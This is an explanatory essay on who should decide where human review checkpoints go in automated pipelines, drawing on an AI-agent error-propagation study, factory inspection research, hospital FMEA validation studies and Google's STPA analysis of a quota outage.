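# Who should decide where human checkpoints sit in an automated pipeline

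## What a human checkpoint does and why its position matters

An automated pipeline is a sequence of steps, some or all of them automated, in which each step works on what the earlier ones produced. Hospitals use pipelines to plan radiotherapy, welfare offices to process claims, and companies to write and release software. A human checkpoint is a point in the pipeline where a person must review the work and can stop, change or approve it before the next step. Reviewers cost money, slow the work down and can't stay attentive indefinitely, so few organisations can put a checkpoint after every step, and somebody has to choose where the checkpoints go.

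A checkpoint's position matters partly because later steps can make an error harder to spot. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four AI agents that writes financial reports from company filings. One agent extracts figures, the next computes changes and ratios, another writes the narrative, and the last reviews the text for consistency without seeing the filings. In their illustration, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing could spot that error at once. But the second agent computes a growth rate from the wrong figure, the writer describes that growth as "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the paragraph because it is well argued.

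Singh and Pawar measured the effect with a planted-error test, in which testers put known errors into the work to see whether reviewers find them. They planted 346 false figures after the first step and had an AI model (GPT-4o, an old model by 2026) audit every step. It flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's. Some of that fall is probably harmless, since agents sometimes drop a figure as they rewrite, and an auditor cannot flag a figure that is no longer there. The percentages do not carry over to human reviewers because the auditor was a model.

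The 72.0% and 50.9% are catch rates, the share of errors reaching a checkpoint that the reviewer detects. A reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error, so false alarms, where the reviewer flags correct work as wrong, also matter. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore treats oversight as a signal-detection problem, in which the overseer has to tell bad outputs from good ones. When errors are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber catches. If 10 items in 1,000 contain an error, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct items will produce 9 catches and about 50 false alarms.

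Reviewers' confidence in their own performance is a poor substitute for either number. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an AI agent's work helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Before, during and after

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight broadly, as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. A checkpoint in the strict sense requires approval before an action, so the pipeline waits until a person lets it continue. Under monitoring, the pipeline keeps running while a person watches and interrupts if something looks wrong. Review of finished work can repair damage or improve the next run, but cannot prevent what has already happened.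 A review the next morning may be fine for a draft report that nobody has read, but it comes too late for a drug dose that a nurse gave the evening before.

A person monitoring an AI system needs to know what it is doing, and with what risks, and needs the opportunity and resources to stop or change it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats these as separate abilities. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists three possible interventions, which are taking over manually, overwriting an output, and stopping the system and calling in its developers.

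Having a person at any of these points does not guarantee effective oversight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

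In Singh and Pawar's experiment, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report when there were no checks. An automatic check after the last agent, when no agent remained to make corrections, reduced this to 58.4%. The same check at every handoff, with corrections passed on to the next agent, reduced it to 16.2%. These two setups differed in the number of checks and in whether an agent could then make corrections, as well as in timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, as Singh and Pawar claim it does.

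### A simple model

The value of a set of checkpoints depends on how many errors arise, how much harm each does, and how many get past every check. For a whole pipeline:

Expected loss = sum over steps of (errors arising) × (harm per error) × (probability that every later check misses the error) + cost of the checks

"Later" includes a check immediately after the step. The drawbacks of the checks include delay and the work that false alarms create. If checks miss errors independently, the probability that all of them miss an error is the product of their miss rates.

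In a hypothetical pipeline, 1,000 items pass through three steps. Ten errors arise at step 1, two at step 2 and four at step 3, for a total of 16. A check after step 1 catches 90% of step 1 errors, or 9, but none of the errors that arise later. A check after step 3 catches 50% of the errors from steps 1 and 2 and 90% of those from step 3, or 5 + 1 + 3.6 = 9.6. By number of errors caught, the late check is slightly better.

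Now suppose a step 1 error does ten units of harm and any other error does one unit. The early check then prevents 90 units of harm and the late check prevents 50 + 1 + 3.6 = 54.6, which reverses their ranking.

| Checks in place | Errors caught (of 16) | Harm prevented (of 106 units) |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 only | 9 | 90 |
| After step 3 only | 9.6 | 54.6 |
| Both, if independent | 14.1 | 99.6 |

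The two checks are equally valuable when a step 1 error is 1.15 times as harmful as the others, so a small disagreement about harm can reverse their ranking and decide where the only reviewer goes. A check's value also depends on which other checks are in place. The late check is worth 54.6 units on its own but adds only 9.6 once the early check is in place, and an organisation should then pay no more than that for it.

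Early errors often do more harm because later work rests on them. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes an AI pipeline for developing economic theory whose designers place human checkpoints according to how hard it would be to reverse a decision late. The only substantive modelling choice at which the pipeline always stops for a human is the equilibrium concept, which defines what counts as a stable outcome. A mistake there invalidates every later proposition, whereas a researcher can tone down an overstated interpretation at any time.

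It is easy to exaggerate how fast errors accumulate. *meta-pipe* (2026), which presents a ten-stage AI pipeline for systematic reviews of research, notes that 95% accuracy at each stage would give only 60% from end to end if errors were independent. It adds that this figure substantially overstates the problem, because people correct some errors along the way and many errors do not cause others.

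### When checks share their blind spots

The model's weakest assumption is that checks miss errors independently, which makes extra reviewers look very effective. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that if one person finds 70% of faults, a second person of equal skill working independently raises the figure to 91%, and a third raises it to 97.3%. But Cymek points out that people who check one after another are rarely independent, because they may find the same errors hard and each usually knows that somebody else is checking too.

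Cymek tested this with a visual search task modelled on reading mammograms. Second inspectors spent significantly less time on the images when they could see the first inspector's marks, but Cymek found no sign of reduced effort when they could not. In both set-ups, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

A machine that checks first seems to have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others worked after a robot that had already marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of images but missed five in the fourth. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five (66%), while students working alone found 4.2 (84%). Five defects is a small test, but the result suggests that a catch rate measured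 on people working alone may be too optimistic for a checkpoint that follows an automated step.

Automatic checks can overlap even more. The three gates in Singh and Pawar's pipeline caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Multiplying the miss rates predicts that 10.6% would get past all three. In fact 23.1% did, so the three gates together caught barely more than the first alone. All three compared figures with reference values by the same rule, so a figure that one gate failed to match would probably get past the others too. Anyone using the model to justify a second or third checkpoint should treat the multiplied miss rate as a best case.

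### What factories learned about placing inspectors

Operations researchers worked on this problem for production lines in the 1960s. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) treated both the location of inspection points and the amount of inspection at each as choices. They showed that the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item or none at each point. In *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, White (1966) proved a similar result for lines on which the defective items that inspectors find are replaced with good ones. Under certain conditions, the best plan at every stage is to inspect the whole batch or none of it.

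If costs are linear, meaning that every inspection costs the same and every escaped defect does the same damage, each inspection at a given stage saves the same expected amount. The factory should therefore inspect every item at that stage if the saving exceeds the price of an inspection, and none otherwise.

*A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968), a master's thesis that White supervised, used this result to compute plans for a line of 48 identical steps. Without inspection, a batch of 1,000 units cost $19,386 in defects. One inspection point at the end cut the total to $4,548, and the best plan, with four points, cut it to $3,580. Doubling the number of points to eight raised the cost by only about 2%, and shifting six points around changed it by less than 0.1%. Precise placement therefore hardly mattered when the steps were identical. When Trippi made each step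 more expensive than the last, the best plan grew to 18 points, packed more closely towards the end. Most of the pipelines that now raise the question have steps that differ greatly.

Trippi also assumes that inspectors never overlook a defect. Human reviewers do, and the share they catch depends on the work they are given. Cymek describes a low-prevalence effect, in which people who rarely see a target often miss it when it appears. If a reviewer's thousandth item gets less scrutiny than the tenth, savings are no longer proportional to the number of items inspected, and the all-or-nothing argument fails. Sending reviewers a well-chosen part of the work may then work better than sending them all of it.

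Later researchers dropped the assumption of perfect inspection. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, found that the best policy usually still divides cases into one range where inspection is worthwhile and one where it is not, though not always. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, found that the inspectors' average error rate can significantly change the number and placement of inspection points, while variation around that average made little difference.

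The data needed to compute the best plan is also hard to get. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, tried to compute one for a Hewlett-Packard factory that put every board through three stages of tests. They gathered a large amount of data but could not do it, because the quality of a board at one stage depends on the checks before it, and the factory's records covered only the one arrangement it had ever used. They instead used a rougher version of the model to recommend dropping one or two of the three stages for each of three board types, with expected savings in inspection cost of between 6.5% and 23%. The managers had leaned towards relying more on the first test and omitting the second, but the analysis led them to omit the first test for a number of boards. The engineers believed that this saved significant money but could not isolate the effect on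 costs or on defects in the field.

### Forecast, value judgement and authority

A decision about where to put a checkpoint contains three different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Deciding where to put a checkpoint partly means forecasting where errors will arise and where a reviewer will be able to see them. In the model, these are the numbers of errors and the catch rates. Evidence can settle both in principle, but there is little so far. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of controls such as approval gates and audit logs in machine-learning pipelines. Many proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic production.

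Deciding where to put a checkpoint is partly a value judgement about which harms matter, how much they matter, and how much delay is acceptable to avoid them. Two people can agree on every error count and catch rate in the worked example and still put the checkpoint in different places, because one thinks a step 1 error is ten times as bad as any other error and the second thinks all errors are equally bad. Trippi, writing about manufactured goods, thought the cost of undetected defects might be the hardest cost to determine in practice. The damage from those defects is largely financial, and the harm from a missed cancer or a wrongly stopped benefit is presumably harder to measure. Some checkpoints also serve purposes other than catching errors. *meta-pipe* has five mandatory human gates, which the paper describes as a way to build trust rather than a proven improvement in quality.

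The remaining part is authority, which covers who may impose the check and who answers for the result. The formula does not include it, but an accurate forecast and a defensible view of the harms are of no use if the person who has them cannot stop the pipeline.

Several parties could decide where a checkpoint goes. The developer of an automated step knows its design and controls whether the pipeline can pause there. The deploying organisation pays the reviewers and holds most of the records, but delays hurt it, so it has a reason to want fewer checks. Operators, the people who run the pipeline and do the reviewing, see problems that never get reported. A regulator can impose a check on an organisation that does not want one, but usually knows less about the particular steps. The people affected by the output bear much of the harm and often have no say. Mitchell and colleagues argue that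 developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, and that it now falls almost entirely on users. If that is right, the people now responsible for catching errors in AI agents' work often had little say in where the checkpoints went.

Whoever decides where the checkpoints go can choose from three main methods. The first is structured risk analysis, in which a team goes through the pipeline before anything goes wrong and asks how each part could fail. The team can score possible failures step by step, as in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), or examine how control over the process could lead to harm, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Structured risk analysis can cover failures that have never happened, but only those the team thinks of.

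In deliberation, participants receive information, discuss a question and then give their judgement. Participants can include the people who run the pipeline or live with its results. Deliberation seems best suited to questions of value, since participants may know little about error rates.

Failure records include incident reports, system logs and near misses, which are errors that somebody caught before they did harm. They show what has gone wrong, but they leave out whatever nobody noticed. They also describe the pipeline only under the checks it had at the time, as at Hewlett-Packard.

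## Hospital risk analyses compared with recorded errors

The value of a structured risk analysis for placing checkpoints depends on how many failures the team misses. Hospitals are a good place to check this because many run failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) and also keep incident reports, which staff usually file voluntarily. FMEA began in military and industrial engineering and reached healthcare in the early 1990s. Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) adapted it to radiotherapy for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*.

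### From a ranking to a checkpoint

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British hospital that treats about 350 such patients a year. The team consisted of two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers. One of the physicists mapped the process in 20 steps and drafted a list of failure modes, the specific ways in which each step can go wrong. Team members then scored every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (how much harm it could do), occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability (how hard it is to detect, with 10 meaning almost impossible). The team met to settle disagreements and ended up with 36 failure modes.

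Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000. A team ranks its failure modes by RPN and starts with the highest. The whole exercise took about 30 hours of staff time.

One of the 36 failure modes was an oncologist outlining the tumour wrongly on the scan. The team scored it 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detectability, which gives an RPN of 120, the seventh highest. The planners and checkers who see the outline next are not doctors and can spot only gross errors. Gilmore and Rowbottom later rescored the failure mode for a subtler error, which would do less harm but happen more often and be harder to spot, and the RPN doubled to 240. They concluded that the lack of review by a second clinician was a key weakness of the process, and that adding such a review would make errors rarer and easier to detect. That review would be a human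 checkpoint directly after outlining.

Choosing that checkpoint took judgement as well as the ranking. If a high RPN comes mainly from the occurrence score, a better form or some automation may help more than a reviewer would. A high detectability score means that the existing checks are weak at that point, which is a reason to add another. AuntMinnie's *Improving radiation oncology safety is a continuous process*, a trade report on a 2011 paper by Terezakis and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, describes how a 14-person committee used its ranking. The committee discussed the 15 highest-ranked failure modes, thought of 79 possible remedies and considered 33 of them for implementation.

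The three scores correspond roughly to the quantities in the expected-loss formula: the harm per error, the number of errors that arise, and the probability that later checks miss an error. But teams mostly estimate the scores from experience. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, assumed that a check by a second person misses 10% of errors. In Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment, students checked after a robot and missed about a third of the defects it had left.

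### Two teams analyse the same process

If FMEA is a reliable way to decide where checks go, two competent teams should reach similar answers. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) tested this with two teams in the same English hospital trust. Each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. The teams worked separately, with the same facilitator and rules.

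The two teams mapped much the same steps and each listed 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so about two thirds of each team's list was missing from the other's. Shebl gives the overlap as 17%, which is 17 out of 100 entries. A fairer figure is probably 20%, because the two lists together contain 83 different failure modes.

An overlap this small suggests that many failures were on neither list. If the teams had worked independently and every failure had been equally easy to think of, there would be a total of about 147 failures (50 × 50 ÷ 17), of which the teams together found 83. The estimate is rough. Obvious failures are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes it too low, while counting the same failure twice because the teams worded it differently would make it too high.

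The scores differed even more. The second team's RPNs for the 17 shared failures added up to 4,518 and the first team's to 1,165. Giving a dose at the wrong time scored 576 with one team and 100 with the other. No failure was in both teams' top five.

Because of these differences, a hospital that could afford only one new measure would probably have put it in a different place depending on which team it asked. The first team's top five included two failures to account for a patient's kidney function when prescribing, and its remedies included an early checkpoint, with pharmacists supervising every prescription. The second team's top two were doses given at the wrong time or rate, which happen after that checkpoint, and it proposed infusion pumps and training for nurses.

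Shebl suspects that team membership explains part of this. The first team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. The second had four pharmacists, compared with two on the first, and mapped two separate pharmacy reviews. People in different professions also seem to score differently. In *A Quantitative Assessment of Safety Measures in a Radiation Oncology Clinic* (2010), about ten staff members scored failure modes individually, and the therapists gave significantly lower severity scores and RPNs than the physicists and treatment planners. So whoever picks the team has some influence over the ranking.

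### What the antibiotic teams missed

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the two teams' results with other evidence from the same hospitals. Shebl shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, also spent time in the laboratories and on ward rounds, and saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped. The evidence supported the teams' lists of failures less well. Only three of 56 other staff members commented on the lists, but one of the three named important omissions, such as checking for allergies.

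The main comparison was with the trust's incident database, which held 52 reports about the two drugs from January 2006 to January 2009. Of these, 22 fell within the scope of the FMEAs, and the teams had foreseen the types of error in 13. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, and neither team had listed them. The teams met in 2009, so these reports would already have been in the database.

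The teams' scores did not match the reports either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams' severity scores were mostly between 5 and 7, but every matching report described minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that reporters knew how each incident had turned out, whereas the teams may have been imagining the worst. Both ratings can be right, and the worst plausible outcome is often more useful for deciding where to place a check. The paper reports correlations of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for frequency, neither of them significant. A correlation as high as 0.77 was presumably not significant because there were very few failures to compare.

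### The same comparison in radiotherapy

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, studied the planning of stereotactic body radiotherapy, which delivers a few large, precisely aimed doses. Their team listed 63 failure modes. The department's reporting system held 33 relevant near misses, 13 of which the team had not foreseen.

In the study by Yang and colleagues, the FMEA team missed 13 of the 33 recorded events (39%), close to the antibiotic teams' 9 out of 22 (41%). The paper reports the share missed as 17% because it divides the 13 by 76, which counts all the possible failures known from either the FMEA or the recorded events. Of those 76, 43 appeared only in the FMEA, so a team could lower this percentage by listing more hypothetical failures, without foreseeing any more of the real ones.

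Other radiotherapy departments have done similar comparisons:

| Analysis | Failure modes listed | Recorded events compared | Events not foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 83 (two teams) | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Yang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 37 | 15 (41%) |
| *A Quantitative Assessment of Safety Measures in a Radiation Oncology Clinic* | 159 | 24 | 14 (58%) |

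The row for Kornek and colleagues includes adverse events and relevant near misses but not reports of mere inconvenience. The last row is uncertain because the sources conflict. According to the 2010 abstract, the FMEA had identified 10 of the 24 events (42%), but AuntMinnie, apparently describing the same analysis, reports that 42% were *not* identified. One of the two must have reversed the figure.

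On either reading, the longest list did no better than the others. The comparison is weak because the lists came from different departments with different reporting habits, but it doesn't support the idea that a long list is complete. The percentages also depend on how broadly a team words its failure modes. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team grouped all undeliverable treatment plans into a single failure mode, whatever the cause, which makes it easier for a recorded event to count as foreseen.

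The kinds of event that teams missed are more informative than the percentages. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's hospital, six of the 13 missed events were delays, three were problems with appointment times, two were failures to take a required image, one was a failure to tell a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed, and one was a rare software fault. Gilmore and Rowbottom noticed that their team had talked mainly about actions done wrongly and had neglected actions not done at all. The omitted antibiotic doses fit the same pattern. A reviewer who waits for a step's output has nothing to review when the step never happens, so a checkpoint that catches omissions has to start from a schedule of what should have happened by then.

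Gilmore and Rowbottom also suspect that scoring leads teams to focus on measurable physical harm and leave out delays and poor communication. How much a delay matters is partly a value judgement, and their team included no patients to make it.

The evidence conflicts on whether the missed failures are less serious. Yang and colleagues found that the 13 missed failures in their study ranked in the lower half by RPN and were significantly less severe than the failures the team had foreseen. The missed failures in Gilmore and Rowbottom's study were also mild on average. But when Kornek and colleagues used incident reports to add 16 failure modes to their original 23, the new ones had RPNs similar to those of the originals. They think this may be because they did not turn reports of trivial problems into failure modes.

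An average can also include a few serious cases. *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract on the Yang study, reports that the department's reporting system had rated three of the 13 missed events severe or critical. The abstract of the 2015 paper omits this and places the 13 in the lower half of the ranking, whereas the earlier abstract put them in the "middle half". The later ranking is presumably better, but three of the 13 could still have been serious, and those three would matter most to anyone placing a checkpoint.

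### What incident reports leave out

All these comparisons are between risk analyses and incident reports, which are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which reporting systems detected about 6% of the adverse events that a systematic review of patient records found, and another in which spontaneous reports identified only 1% of prescribing errors.

The sample is also skewed by profession. Kapur, Goode and colleagues (2013), in *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine*, found that therapists filed 62.9% of the reports in their New York department and radiation oncologists 0.4%. No clinician filed any of the 38 reports in Gilmore and Rowbottom's study. But doctors outline tumours and prescribe doses, and other staff often cannot see a subtle error in that work. A hospital that placed checkpoints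 by counting reports would tend to put them where staff report errors conscientiously, and could easily overlook the outlining step.

A recorded event that is missing from a team's list shows that the list was incomplete, unless the team deliberately excluded that kind of failure. But a listed failure that nobody has reported shows very little, since it may be rare, well controlled, or common and unnoticed. The 43 failure modes that only Yang's FMEA identified could be any of these. In Kornek and colleagues' department, staff filed 304 reports in about 15 months, but 12 of the 23 original failure modes never appeared in them. For those the team had expected to see, Kornek and colleagues could not tell whether prevention was working or staff were not reporting them.

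They also tried to use the reports to test the team's occurrence scores. They had enough evidence to change only one score, for missing or wrongly drawn outlines of healthy organs, which had 68 reports. If staff reported only one error in ten, a monthly failure would appear in the reports about once a year. The mismatch between scores and reports in the antibiotic study is therefore weak evidence against the scores.

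### Multiplying ranks

The RPN is also a product of ordinal scores, a problem that better data would not fix. Ordinal scores rank failures without specifying how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so it is unclear what the product measures.

Shebl and colleagues, drawing on work by the engineer Bowles, describe some consequences of multiplying the scores. A frequent, minor failure scored 3 × 8 × 8 and a rare, serious one scored 8 × 3 × 8 both have an RPN of 192. Adding one point of severity raises the first RPN by 64 but the second by only 24. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 distinct RPNs, and the values 60, 72 and 120 each come from 24 different combinations.

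In the scoring guide that Kapur and colleagues used, the third step on the ten-step frequency scale is one failure in 3,000 checklists and the eighth is one in 40, so a failure on the eighth step happens 75 times as often. For the two failures with an RPN of 192 to cause the same expected harm, a severity of 8 would have to be 75 times as bad as a severity of 3. The two failures tie even if nobody on the team has agreed to that ratio or noticed it. Because each step on such a scale multiplies the frequency, adding the scores would come closer to expected loss than multiplying them, provided the other two scales worked the same way.

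### Putting severity first

One reply to this criticism is to keep the scores but not multiply them. Gilmore and Rowbottom subtract one from each score and write the results side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first. Their team scored treating the wrong patient 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. Its RPN of 40 ranked 31st of 36, below many failures that would do far less harm. The failure with the highest RPN, 400, was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily. With the new method, treating the wrong patient has the code 911, which puts it in the top four. Only four failure modes were in the top ten by both methods.

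A code like this ranks failures by severity and uses frequency only to break ties. A severity 9 failure that happens once a decade therefore outranks a severity 8 failure that happens every week. Some hospitals may want that, but it is a value judgement and they should make it knowingly.

The car industry has a less extreme alternative called "action priority", which its American and German trade bodies introduced in 2019. It is a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores, giving severity the most weight and detectability the least. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the traditional method. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failure modes in a generic radiotherapy process. The main comparison used the highest severity,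 lowest occurrence and average detectability score for each failure mode. Action priority rated seven failure modes as high or medium priority. The traditional method, which selects the top quarter by RPN plus anything with a severity of at least 8, selected the same seven and 23 more.

Rangel and colleagues found action priority quicker to use, and they suggest that it is less sensitive to differences between scorers. Their own results make the second point doubtful:

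| How the physicists' scores were combined | Selected by action priority | Selected by the traditional method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest severity, lowest occurrence, average detectability | 7 | 30 |
| Average of every score | 8 | 24 |
| Highest of every score | 38 | 30 |

The short list depends heavily on how the group combines its scores, and it leaves out serious failures. Of the 23 failure modes that only the traditional method selected, 16 had a severity of 8 or 9, including a collision with the patient and the use of a seriously wrong version of the treatment plan. Action priority left them out mainly because at least one physicist thought they were rare.

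The physicists found detectability the hardest score to agree on, even after discussion. Rangel and colleagues see its low weight in action priority as an advantage, because it directs effort towards preventing errors, which they expect to work better than adding checks. That may be right as a general policy, but it makes action priority less useful for deciding where to put a reviewer you already have, because detectability is the score that bears most directly on that decision.

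They also point out that none of the three scores measures how many patients an error affects, and they suggest adding a fourth that does. A mistake in one patient's file harms one patient, whereas a machine fault can affect everyone treated until the next quality check. They did not compare either ranking with recorded incidents. Neither method can rank a failure that is missing from the list.

### Using both sources

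Shebl and colleagues suggest that FMEA teams consult incident databases and audits when listing failure modes. Yang and colleagues, Gilmore and Rowbottom, and Kornek and colleagues also favour combining FMEA with recorded data. A second team can also lengthen the list, and in Shebl's study it added 33 failure modes to the first team's 50. But neither team thought of omitted doses, which a search of the trust's own database would have found.

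Kapur and colleagues used both sources to choose a checkpoint. Fifteen staff members from across the department carried out the FMEA, guided partly by past incident reports. The department then introduced six measures. One was peer review of cases before treatment planning, much like the checkpoint that Gilmore and Rowbottom's hospital lacked. Another was a "no-fly" policy, under which staff postpone a patient's treatment if they would otherwise have to rush high-risk tasks. Over three years, delays in high-risk tasks fell by about half, and incident reporting rose by 47% with no increase in adverse events. Because the department introduced several measures and had no comparison group, we can't tell from these results how much the peer review contributed. Finding out would require measuring the reviewers' catch rate, ideally with a planted-error test.

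## Google's use of STPA on its production systems

An FMEA team looks for steps that could fail, but an accident can happen even when no step has failed. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed, disabling the cars when the ferries moved, and tow trucks had to remove them.

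Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems like this in advance. It is based on a causal model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents happen because the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks, but also because two working parts interact badly or a controller's model of the process is wrong.

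*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) dates Google's first use of STPA to 2020. Google has since applied the method to some of its most complex software, though it still describes itself as "exploring" the causal model. Its published work is useful here because it covers an outage that somebody had several weeks to prevent.

### The four steps

Klein and colleagues explain the method with a decision software engineers often face. A new version of an online service is running, and an engineer has to decide whether to roll it back to the previous one.

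The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system would not accept, such as lost revenue or an injury. They then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In the example, the hazard is a service returning errors. A system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time before any loss occurs, which gives people time to act. Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to define the losses. Whoever does so makes a value judgement, at the start of the analysis, about which harms count.

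Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller, a person or software, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, its working picture of the process's state. In the example, the engineer is the controller, the service is the process and a rollback is the command. The feedback consists of error reports, the timing of recent releases and customer complaints.

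The analysts then go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types:

| How the command is unsafe | Rollback example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The engineer does not roll back while the service is returning errors |
| Giving it does harm | The engineer rolls back to a version that no longer works with the rest of the system |
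| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer rolls back long after the errors began |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The engineer keeps rolling back after the old version starts returning errors |

Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could happen, or how a safe command could have no effect. They look at the controller's decision, the feedback, the path the command takes and the process itself. Klein and colleagues give an example of each for a faulty version that stays in service. The engineer may assume that a developer who shares the on-call duty is dealing with the alert. The alerts may go to the wrong group. The engineer may order a rollback but lack permission for it, a problem the release system reports only when the rollback is due to start. Or the old version may be unable to restart because it needs another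 service that somebody has switched off.

A reviewer at a human checkpoint is also a controller, so an organisation can analyse a proposed checkpoint in the same way. It can ask whether the reviewer might misjudge good information or receive bad information, and whether an order to stop would arrive and still have an effect.

STPA produces constraints that the system must satisfy, but it has no step for placing reviewers. The team decides whether to enforce each constraint with a redesign, an automatic check or a person. A human checkpoint makes sense where a controller could act on an incorrect model of the process and a person could notice the error in time. The checkpoint belongs between the controller's decision and its effect, and the reviewer needs feedback that would reveal the error.

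### The 2021 quota outage

*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article by Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google, published by the computing association USENIX, describes the outage. Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's use and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it was given.

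In 2021 the rightsizer received wrong usage data for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes what appears to be the same outage and gives the wait as 30 days. Holthaus adds that there were indicators of the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them.

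The table describes the case in STPA's terms. Entries marked "Google" follow the published analysis, while those marked "Illustration" are not Google's and extend it to a human checkpoint.

| Element | In the quota case | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The quota rightsizer | Google |
| Control action | Reduce a service's quota | Google |
| Feedback | Usage figures from the quota service | Google |
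| Unsafe control action | The rightsizer reduces a quota below what the service needs | Google |
| Scenario | The usage figures are too low, and the rightsizer responds to them as designed | Google |
| Safeguard that failed | A wait of several weeks, with no notice to anyone | Google |
| Human controller | An engineer responsible for the service, who can cancel a pending cut | Illustration |
| Unsafe control action by the engineer | The engineer does not cancel a cut that is too deep | Illustration |
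| Feedback the engineer needs | Notice of the cut, with a usage figure from a separate source | Illustration |

Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google had put a lot of work into the algorithm that adjusts quotas. Google's engineers understood the feedback less well, because the usage figure came from several data collectors and complicated logic for combining their data. The article lists four conditions for controlling a process: a goal, a means of acting, a model of the process and a way of observing its state. During the wait, people at Google could have acted, but nobody was observing the process.

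In the illustration, the checkpoint comes as soon as the rightsizer schedules a cut, so the engineer has the full 30-day wait to look into it. Suppose a service has a quota of 1,000 units and uses 800, but faulty data puts its use at 300 and the rightsizer schedules a cut to 400. An engineer who sees only the 300 and the 400 will probably notice nothing wrong, so a notice with just those figures might not have prevented the outage. If the notice also includes the figure of 800, measured separately on the machines that run the service, the engineer can stop the cut.

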